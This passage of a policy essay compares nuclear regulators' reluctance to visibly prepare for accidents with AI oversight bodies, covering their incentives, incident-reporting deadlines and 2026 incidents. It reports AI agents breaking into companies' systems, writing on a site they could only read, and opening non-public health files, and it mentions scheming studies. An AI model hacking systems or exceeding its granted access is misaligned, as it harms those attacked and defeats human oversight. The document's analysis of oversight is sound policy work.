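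These opinions seem fairly firm. When the researchers asked people what came to mind about disaster spending, before mentioning prevention or relief, 30% brought up prevention, nearly as many as brought up relief. Arguments for relief reduced support for putting prevention first from 0.80 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, but support for putting relief first was still only 0.55 after people had heard both sides. Support for spending more on prevention fell by 6.6 points between 2021 and 2023, as the COVID-19 pandemic became less prominent, but people still preferred prevention to relief.

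The same study tested whether people would vote accordingly. Each respondent considered an imaginary governor seeking re-election who either had or had not increased spending on prevention or relief. Governors who spent more had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Spending more on prevention increased the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief. Gailmard and Patty's model predicts that voters would punish a governor for spending more on prevention. Respondents also did not find possible corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief, though nothing in the description suggested that this governor was corrupt.

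The study's election results are much weaker evidence than its surveys. The researchers found 12 state ballot measures on disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. Legislatures had put 11 of these to voters at general elections, and voters approved nine (82%), compared with 75% of all such proposals over a similar period. With so few cases, that is a difference of about one measure. Legislators may also have waited for a favourable moment, such as the aftermath of a disaster. The researchers could compare a poll with the result for only one measure, a Californian flood-protection bond in 2006, which had 60% support in the poll and won 64% of the vote. These results suggest that people will vote for prevention when asked directly, but they are not evidence that politicians who spend on it keep their seats.

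Nicholas Short, one of the study's three authors, has said it is simply wrong to assume that voters may punish such spending. But Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that he thinks a backlash is unlikely if the project is not wasteful, has support from both parties, and is explained as necessary to avoid catastrophic losses. An official who holds the implied-risk objection would find the last condition the hardest to meet, because it means telling people that a catastrophe could happen.

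Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. Among those who received no information about how well preparation works, the median person gave it 48%. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is less than half, while *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* treats it as evidence of strong support. Between 1985 and 2010, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, so preparedness received about 3% of the total. The public apparently wants much more spent on preparation than the government spends, even if it wants slightly more spent on relief than on preparation.

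One group in this survey read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They allocated about $5 million more to preparing than people who had not read this, who averaged $44 million. So a reminder of a catastrophe, together with the news that preparing works, increased support. A separate question asked about a local dam that would save $20 million. Cutting its price from $14 million to $2 million raised average support only from 63 to about 68 on a 100-point scale. People who had lived through a disaster did not support preparing any more than others did.

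Politicians may misjudge what the public wants. Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor surveyed state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (2022), and found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. After learning what their state spent, people wanted it to spend about six times as much on both. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief on the research, reports that legislators are more willing to spend on relief and typically think the public cares more about it. A regulator could be equally wrong about whether the public would be alarmed, and a sincere but mistaken fear of a scare can still decide policy.

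### Why the surveys and the elections disagree

The simplest explanation is that voters cannot reward spending they haven't heard of. In the three years before the 2000 election, the federal government spent $1.59 per person on preparedness and $34.50 on relief. Journalists also tend to cover the relief effort after a storm rather than the repair of a levee beforehand. Survey respondents, by contrast, learn exactly what the governor did. If voters simply don't know about preparations, politicians might win votes by publicising them, and there is a hint of this in the Project Impact counties.

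Ignorance would also make the election returns less useful for testing the implied-risk objection. A measure that hardly anyone noticed could not have alarmed many people, so the lack of a detectable penalty does not show that people would stay calm about a measure they did notice. The best test would use measures that voters could not overlook, but they could have overlooked much of the federal spending that Healy and Malhotra studied.

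Surveys have the opposite weakness, because they make the measure very noticeable but ask people to spend hypothetical money. The hypothetical governor had no opponent, and real voters also have to consider wages, wars and party loyalty. Each person in that experiment rated several governors who differed only in their disaster spending, which may have exaggerated the importance of that spending, although the result was similar when the researchers used only each person's first rating. Quite possibly, most Americans approve of preparing but very few would change their vote over it.

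The studies also concern different offices. Healy and Malhotra measured support for the president's party, while the survey asked about a state governor, whom people may hold more directly responsible for local protection. Healy and Malhotra also checked whether voters rewarded governors for federal spending and found that voters did not, but they had no comparable test for states' own spending.

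### Appointed regulators and licensed industries

Most people already know that rivers flood and hurricanes destroy houses, so a new levee reveals little about the danger. It also doesn't cast doubt on a regulator's earlier judgement, because regulators don't license natural hazards. Tablets near a reactor may cast such doubt, because a regulator licensed the reactor. Strong public support for flood defences is therefore only weak evidence that people would welcome tablets without losing confidence in the plant.

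Nuclear regulators also answer to ministers and legislators rather than directly to voters. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* suggests that even elected politicians may respond more to small, vocal groups than to the general public. A regulator could therefore lose support over a measure that frightened nobody and that most people favoured.

An experiment could test the objection more directly. Researchers could describe the same nuclear plant to three groups of people who live near one. They could tell the first group that the regulator had ordered tablets for that plant alone, the second that the law requires tablets at every plant, and the third nothing about tablets. They could then ask everyone how likely an accident is, how safe they would feel living near the plant, whether they trust the regulator, and whether they want the plant to close. If the objection is right, tablets ordered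 for one plant should make people more likely to want it closed, and tablets required everywhere should have much less effect.

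## How AI oversight bodies are set up, and which incentives follow

Most of the public bodies that oversee advanced AI cannot license it, ban it or fine anyone. The British and American institutes test models that companies choose to show them, and a new White House task force will write recommendations. The European Union's AI Office does have legal powers, and California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to report serious incidents. Who created these bodies, who funds them and what other duties they have largely determine whether they share the old nuclear regulators' reasons to avoid visibly preparing for accidents.

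### Two institutes that dropped the word "safety"

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in a speech in October 2023. He said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that people need not lose sleep over this and he did not want to be alarmist. He was plainly thinking about how the public would react, but he still named the worst case. He argued for the institute on the grounds that only the companies were testing their models, and governments should not let them mark their own homework.

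The United States set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Biden administration put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce.

Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025. In February Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. He also presented the change as a way to help Britain adopt AI and grow its economy. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise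 of national security".

The institutes' names changed more than their work did. Kyle said that the British institute's work would stay the same, and FedScoop found the American centre's main role "more or less the same" as before. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the American centre did get some new tasks, including looking for hidden back doors in foreign AI systems and guarding against excessive regulation by foreign governments.

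"Security" suggests an attacker, while "safety" suggests that the product itself may fail. The NRC made a similar distinction when it supported potassium iodide for victims of terrorism but refused it for people living near reactors. The new names may therefore have made it easier for both governments to discuss danger without criticising an industry they wanted to encourage. But Kyle and Lutnick each gave another reason for the names, and security risks were also among the easiest for the institutes to test.

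### What the institutes depend on

The American centre, CAISI, needs developers' goodwill to see unreleased models because its arrangements with them are voluntary. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The announcement also describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Its staff therefore have to examine companies while keeping them willing to cooperate.

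An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to the most powerful models 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The order's text in the Federal Register (2026) makes it American policy "to promote AI innovation and security". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

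The institutes also recruit from the companies they test. Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of AI safety, used to work at OpenAI. But an industry background does not always bring influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as the centre's director after four days, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned within months. The head of NIST now also runs the centre.

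The American centre also has much less money than the British institute. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer counts $15 million for this year, including half of a two-year loan, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

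The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but it seems to have more influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the institute with finding several vulnerabilities in recent models and the American centre with none. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for work on AI safety, so the publication's journalists may be inclined to favour stronger oversight bodies.

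### Bodies that can compel a developer

The European Commission created its AI Office in 2024, partly to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Through the office, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the office.

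The AI Office also has a fairly clear dual mandate. One of its units deals with AI safety, while others support research and encourage businesses to adopt AI. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the European Parliament in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By 2025 she was promising to cut red tape for AI companies, and that November the Commission proposed postponing some of the Act's rules as part of a plan to simplify digital regulation. The postponement would mainly affect rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, so it was not a retreat from her warning about extinction.

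California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. In their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a policy of "trust but verify" that would protect innovation while checking companies' claims. They publicly acknowledged that "even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent 100%" of serious harm, and proposed a system for reporting harmful events.

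Newsom signed a narrower law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

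California chose its Office of Emergency Services, which already plans for earthquakes and wildfires. The office does not license AI models or promote the companies that make them, so in theory it should be fairly willing to prepare for AI accidents. But the law mainly has it collect reports, which it can do without planning for a disaster.

New York gave a similar job to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. From January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that legislators in Illinois were also considering whether to require published safety plans and annual outside audits.

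| Body | Duty to promote AI | Dependence on developers | Power to compel them | Who controls and funds it | Role in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None of its own, but its ministry has one | Voluntary access to models; recruits from industry | None | Technology ministry | Advises other bodies |
| US centre in NIST | Yes, innovation is part of its task | Voluntary access to models; recruits from industry | None | Commerce Department; Congress votes the money | None of its own |
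| US Super Intelligence Force | Yes, it must help keep America ahead | Consults companies | None announced | President | Recommends how government should respond |
| EU AI Office | Yes, alongside enforcement | Needs their information but can demand it | Information, changes, withdrawal and fines | European Commission | Receives incident reports; can help force a model's withdrawal |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No | Relies on reports the law requires | Through the attorney general | Governor and legislature | Yes, for disasters in general |
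| New York's new office | Not for AI | Relies on reports the law requires | Through the attorney general | State financial regulator | Receives incident reports |

Even the bodies with legal powers rely on companies to notice incidents and describe them honestly. Many governments have not arranged for such reports. The World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, reviewed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). It found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions, but fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Alibaba, Huawei and other technology companies contributed to the review. It used only public information, so it could have missed confidential arrangements.

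### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reports that technology executives had earlier suggested slowing the development of the most advanced AI to avoid risking a loss of control. Each company promised to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also agreed to hire an independent evaluator, make an independent board committee responsible for the whole system, and have an internal team check its controls. The signatories added that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

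The accord also commits companies to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human help, had broken into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The president signed a document that treats the industry's own products as a possible source of harm, which is evidence against the idea that his administration simply wanted to keep the danger quiet.

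However, all four layers of the accord concern controls inside the companies or checks on those controls. None includes measures to protect people outside the companies if the controls fail. An administration that disliked visible measures would prefer this arrangement, but we would also expect it from any agreement with companies, since they can promise only what they control.

The accord could also be symbolic. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method. The administration has not explained how it will check compliance, and the Associated Press notes that companies can limit an outside evaluator's access or stop using that evaluator. Oil companies' spill plans failed partly because nobody with power over the companies had tested their claims, and under the accord AI companies would choose their own examiners.

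Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump wanted "tremendous self-policing" and ruled out federal regulation of AI, although El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that some industry leaders had asked for it in the preceding weeks.

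On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* quotes the order as saying that government language should reflect the technology's "limitless opportunities", and suggests that Trump thinks AI's only problem is its branding. The American centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in three years.

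The order shows that the administration cares what message its wording sends. But researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, and many of their worst fears are about such a system. A duller name would have better suited officials trying to avoid alarm.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton, a lawyer, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

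The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and on the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's subjects include energy, the water supply and emergency services. It will also consider whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches. Two Democratic members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, doubted that the force would produce lasting protection. The force may not last long, since its charter allows for extending its work or transferring it elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

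### Where the nuclear comparison fits

The American centre is part of a department whose mission is to create conditions for economic growth. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving it to another department because that mission could conflict with safety. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission because of a more direct version of the same conflict. In Britain, the ministry that employs the AI Security Institute's staff also leads the government's plan to spread AI through the economy. The institute is not required to promote AI, but its budget depends on ministers who are promoting it.

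Governments also see AI as a race. Clayton's remark expresses that concern, and the Trump administration argues that too much regulation would help China. Such a government may resist preparing for accidents because it fears looking hesitant to investors or rivals, even if its own citizens would take the preparations calmly. This fear resembles the implied-risk objection, but reassuring the public would not remove it.

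Like other safety regulators, AI oversight bodies also depend on the industry's knowledge. An AI institute that sees only what developers provide could miss something as important as the Boeing simulator test that the FAA apparently never heard about. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn told the Associated Press that the role of government testing becomes unclear if the largest companies are also encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire others to do it.

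Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked officials at the American centre to report to it informally. Some critics expect the centre to lose what independence it has, and fear that its findings could now be altered or toned down to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. Neither the former officials nor the critics gave an example of a finding that the White House had changed.

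Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, objects to treating model safety mainly as a national security matter, because that encourages secrecy. But secrecy could let an AI oversight body prepare without alarming anyone, which was hardly possible with potassium iodide. A bank, for example, can repair its software before customers hear of a threat. Secrecy would also leave the public with little way of knowing whether the oversight body had prepared.

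### Where it breaks down

Nuclear companies told the public that their reactors were safe, whereas leading AI developers say publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's share prospectus lists "existential risk to humanity" among the risks to investors, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American testing centre more money and support. Because AI developers already say their technology could be disastrous, a government that rehearses for an AI disaster reveals much less than a nuclear regulator would have by handing out iodine tablets.

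An official who has tested a model in secret and then orders an exercise is harder to dismiss than a company warning about its own product. Companies list unlikely dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and people may take dramatic warnings as boasts about how powerful a product is.

Many people already worry about AI. Tom's Hardware cites a poll in which 79% of Americans considered AI safety more important than having the most advanced models. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which Californians were more evenly divided, with 48% worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% optimistic or excited. In the stockpile example, a regulator did better by being open than by staying silent once its public was suspicious enough. These polls suggest that AI oversight bodies may be closer to that position than nuclear regulators were in the 1970s.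 But the polls measure general worry, and people might still react strongly to news of one specific danger.

The institutes were also founded because of the risk, so they may gain from stressing it, as Niskanen's theory of budget-seeking bureaus suggests. In the United States, concern about the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model helped start talks in Congress about strengthening the testing centre. Transformer reports that one bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and that a draft of another would authorise $100 million.

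Critics have accused both governments and companies of exaggerating the dangers of AI. Lutnick was criticizing the regime his department had inherited when he complained about the "guise of national security". Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That October, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. In this kind of capture, a company exaggerates the danger to get rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

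Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, made a more careful sceptical case in a 2025 essay. They consider AI a normal technology that will spread over decades, and oppose drastic policies based on speculation about superintelligence. But they also want governments to make society more resilient to AI failures and misuse. Someone can therefore believe that the institutes overstate the risk of catastrophe and still want much more preparedness.

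In 2025 several researchers at the British institute criticised studies of AI "scheming", in which a model appears to pursue hidden goals, for relying too heavily on anecdotes. This does not fit the charge of exaggeration, because an agency interested only in raising alarm would not have challenged those studies.

The nuclear comparison also assumes that the oversight body itself denies the danger, as Japan's NISA did when it objected to wider emergency zones. In the United States, the pressure has come largely from politicians. The White House removed the centre's director in April, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, though its staff went on testing models. If politicians are the obstacle, a more courageous director will achieve little, and a law that fixed the centre's duties and budget would help more.

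Politicians have not consistently played the danger down either. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block two of Anthropic's models, and the government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Blocking a well-known product is far more alarming than holding a drill. According to Transformer, the decision to block Anthropic's models resulted from a struggle for influence among the president's advisers and several business leaders, in which the testing centre played little part. An administration this divided may have no settled view on what to tell the public.

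Those decisions could eventually make the nuclear comparison fit better. So far, the American centre has not had to certify any model as safe, so it can report a danger without admitting a mistake. If a government examines each powerful model for 30 days and then allows its release, people may reasonably treat the release as official approval. Preparing for an accident with that model would then cast doubt on the government's judgement, as providing tablets near a licensed reactor did.

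Congress may soon decide how formal this role becomes. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, wants the new Congress to set AI safety standards after Democrats take the majority in January (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). One existing proposal would have the centre license independent auditors and require developers to use one, though developers would not have to follow the auditors' advice. The centre would then be answerable for the quality of the auditors but would not have approved the models itself, so it would have less reason to deny that a model could fail.

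## What AI oversight bodies have done to prepare and to disclose

Public bodies have so far done more to ensure they hear about AI accidents than to limit the damage. The European Union, California and New York have set deadlines for reporting incidents, and China has included AI in its national emergency plan. There is less evidence that governments have rehearsed how they would respond to a report. In 2026 AI agents broke into several companies' systems and took over a website, so officials also had to decide how much to tell the public.

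### What could be ready in advance

Pre-positioned measures against a reactor accident are often objects, such as tablets or sirens. For AI, most of them are agreements about who will do what:

- A reporting duty with a deadline makes a company tell a public authority soon after its system causes harm, so that the authority can warn others who use the same system.
- A named lead agency saves ministries from arguing during an emergency about who is in charge.
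- A rehearsed plan sets out who decides and who carries out each decision. The rehearsal shows which parts don't work.
- An agreed way to suspend a system settles beforehand who can order a company to switch off a model, and how hospitals or banks that rely on it will cope.
- Reserve capacity keeps services running without the failed system. A pharmacy might go back to paper prescriptions, for example.
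- A channel to other governments lets officials warn each other, or explain that an attack came from a runaway system and not from a hostile state.

Hardly anyone outside government would notice most of these measures, so the implied-risk objection should be weaker here than it was for tablets and sirens. One exception is when a government asks ordinary people to take part, for instance by keeping some cash at home. Another is incident reports that become public, because each one concerns a particular company's product.

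### Deadlines for reporting

The EU AI Act requires developers to report incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines in days. The deadline is longer for serious harm to people, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the code with Chinese guidance and American state laws.

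| Rule | Event | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority |
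| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the financial regulator |

According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the two-day deadline applies even if a company only reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption. The requirement that the disruption be "irreversible" is more of a problem. If an AI agent shut down a payments network and engineers restored it on the third day, the company could argue that the disruption was reversible and that the two-day deadline never applied.

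The code also addresses a company's version of the implied-risk objection. A developer may hesitate to report an incident if the report looks like a confession. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* therefore has signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, compares this to European privacy law, under which reporting a data breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

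The Commission has also presented incident reporting as good for public confidence. It drafted separate guidance for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and a Commission notice lists building public trust among the aims of those rules. The notice doesn't prove what officials privately expect, but its position is the opposite of what Japan's nuclear regulator argued in 2006. The EU has since postponed its high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

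California's law, which took effect in January 2026, keeps individual incident reports out of the state's public records. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature an anonymised summary each year, so Californians may learn how many incidents there were without learning whose model was involved. This protects companies' reputations and may also make them more willing to report.

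Zhang and colleagues expect California's 24-hour rule to let the state respond quickly, but the state can do so only if somebody has planned a response before the report arrives. Bommasani and colleagues point out that existing regulators could handle some of the risks that incident reports reveal, without new AI-specific powers. For example, a health department could warn hospitals about a faulty diagnostic tool, but it would need to receive the report in time and know that it was responsible for acting.

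### AI in national emergency plans

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security next to earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". According to Zhang and colleagues, President Xi Jinping called two months later for early warnings and emergency response for AI. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover four stages from prevention to recovery.

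The Chinese government promotes AI energetically but has still mentioned an AI emergency in a public plan. This is an easy test of the implied-risk objection, though, because readers can learn very little from a long list of hazards about how dangerous any one of them is.

The practical value of China's plans is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues call the country's mechanisms for AI emergency preparedness underdeveloped, and note that most current rules concern harmful content and ordinary security problems. They propose that developers commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. They compare these measures to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. In the terms used for reactors, the proposal is mostly prevention, so a country could adopt all of it and still have no plan for restoring a power grid that an AI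 system had shut down.

The American government has also discussed AI failures openly. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended adding AI to the standards and playbooks that federal agencies already use for cyber incidents, so that a failing system would do less damage to critical services. Most of the plan was about winning an international race in AI, but the White House evidently saw no contradiction in also admitting that the technology could fail.

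Using the arrangements for cyber incidents is practical because the response teams already exist. It also fits the theory that governments prepare more readily for attackers than for faults in an industry they promote. We can't tell from the plan alone which reason mattered more.

On 25 September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. This could reduce the danger that one government mistakes a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. The channel would have to work within hours, but diplomats can agree to one long before anyone decides who will staff it at night.

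### How 24 countries compare

The World Internet Conference review, dated November 2026, compares what governments in 24 countries have in place. Its researchers checked public documents from each country against 130 yes-or-no questions, grouped into 22 indicators, and gave each country a tier on every indicator, from S (the best) to D. They counted laws and institutions that existed on 31 August 2026, along with exercises, warnings and other actions since January 2024.

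The review describes countries in the top two tiers as having "relatively stable arrangements". Several of its indicators concern preparedness, but it gives no overall scores or rankings.

| Capability | Countries in the top two tiers | Main conditions for the second tier |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI risks | 16 of 24 | A body with this job and an official risk report, plus regular publication or warnings |
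| Responding to incidents | About 40% | An emergency plan covering AI; arrangements for coordination, review or recovery; and an exercise or a real response |
| Sharing information and holding exercises across borders | 7 of 24 | A multinational exercise with an AI scenario, plus a sharing agreement or joint warnings |
| Receiving incident reports | 6 of 24 | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and a record of handling a real incident |
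| Controlling deployment | 5 of 24 | Rules on deployment, a way to suspend or withdraw a system, and a record of restricting one |

These figures seem at first to count against the implied-risk objection. Sixteen governments had official reports on AI risks and either published them regularly or issued warnings, which anyone paying attention would be likely to notice. Fewer had arrangements for responding, although a response plan can be kept private. Officials who mainly feared causing alarm would be expected to make response plans more often than they published reports or issued warnings.

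But a review of public documents misses unpublished ones, and governments are more likely to publish a risk report than an emergency plan. The gap between monitoring and responding may therefore be smaller than it looks.

The conditions also make some figures low for reasons other than neglect. A country with a good reporting law and no incidents could not reach the second tier for incident reporting, because it would have no record of handling one. The same applies to a government that could suspend a dangerous model but has never needed to. The count of six countries in the top tiers, however, may overstate the number of different reporting systems, because the researchers counted EU rules separately for France, Germany and Italy.

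To reach the review's second tier for incident response, a government needed a written plan and either an exercise or a real response. This standard is harder to meet with a symbolic plan than a simple count of documents would be. But the researchers did not assess the quality of the exercises, so the limited ones that satisfied FEMA in the 1980s might have counted.

### Who knew about the incidents of 2026, and when

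In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked into three companies during security tests. Commission officials said both developers had informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Financial Express, but did not say how long before. The Commission could not yet fine such companies, so it was receiving some information without the threat of a fine.

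In a third case, thousands of OpenAI agents left results and hints for one another on a German website for software developers from 11 May to 2 July, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* reports that the agents had permission to read the site but not to write on it. Four outside researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that the company's leadership had known about it for weeks.

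On 7 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but he would not say when. Either the company waited for weeks and filed only after the researchers published, or the Commission knew about the incident before the public did and said nothing.

There may be an innocent reason for this, since the AI Act requires the Commission to keep companies' information confidential and the case was still open. It is also unclear whether OpenAI missed a deadline. Nobody had shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, and The Next Web found no obvious deadline in the code for a model that misbehaves without doing damage.

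Models that a company uses internally are another source of uncertainty. The Act's reporting duty applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research model it had never released. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the agents on the German website also ran on an unreleased model. A rule that exempts unreleased models could leave out the newest and least tested ones.

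A Commission spokesman confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* that OpenAI filed no formal report on a further incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Informal contact may be quicker than a formal report, but it leaves less of a record for anyone who later wants to check what officials knew.

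The Commission spoke frankly about the German case once it was public. The Brussels Times quotes Regnier as saying it was "not the first time that control over AI agents has been lost". A regulator determined to reassure people would probably not have mentioned the earlier cases, but Regnier was confirming what newspapers had already reported, and if the implied-risk objection is right, officials become more candid once the public has the news. The Commission had also begun to use its new powers before the researchers published. Infobae reports that on 1 September the Commission confirmed it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers.

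Other governments disclosed incidents themselves. In August 2026 the British institute published an account of unsanctioned actions by models it was testing. The Australian government disclosed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Both disclosures could have made people more wary of AI, and the British institute published its account even though it depends on developers' goodwill. An agency that put the industry's reputation first would probably have shared such findings only with the companies.

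The American record is more mixed. No federal AI law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, and the Super Intelligence Force has not yet advised on whether a law should require such reports. The testing centre had also stopped publishing its assessments, so Americans were less likely than the British to hear about such behaviour from their own government's testers.

### A stricter reporting regime

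Some of these gaps come from defining an incident by the harm it causes. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a different definition for the United States. Before releasing a powerful model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in that argument, whether or not it caused harm.

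If a developer had claimed that its agents could not bypass limits on what they may do online, and the agents then wrote on a website they were only allowed to read, the event would have weakened that claim. The developer would therefore have had to report it within 24 hours of discovering it. A government agency could then coordinate efforts to contain the damage, and later investigate the cause and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

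Ortega borrowed parts of this design from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which he argues set clear criteria for an incident and include near misses. Counting near misses also helps answer the implied-risk objection. If every developer regularly has to report small failures, a single report reveals less about the company that files it, and officials get used to handling reports before a serious one arrives.

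The proposal has weaknesses. Ortega limits it to models that the public can use, so it would not have covered the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, although he notes that developers could in principle write such cases earlier. Developers would also write the claims themselves, and a vague claim is harder to weaken than a precise one. A strict agency could reject vague claims, but it would need enough experts to recognise them.

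A 24-hour deadline also depends on somebody noticing the incident. Outside researchers, not the AI Office, found the activity on the German website. Ortega suggests that users and companies that build on a model may also need a way to report incidents. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter asked the AI Office to set up a whistleblower channel that allows anonymous communication (their statement is in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter).

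### Have AI bodies refused to prepare?

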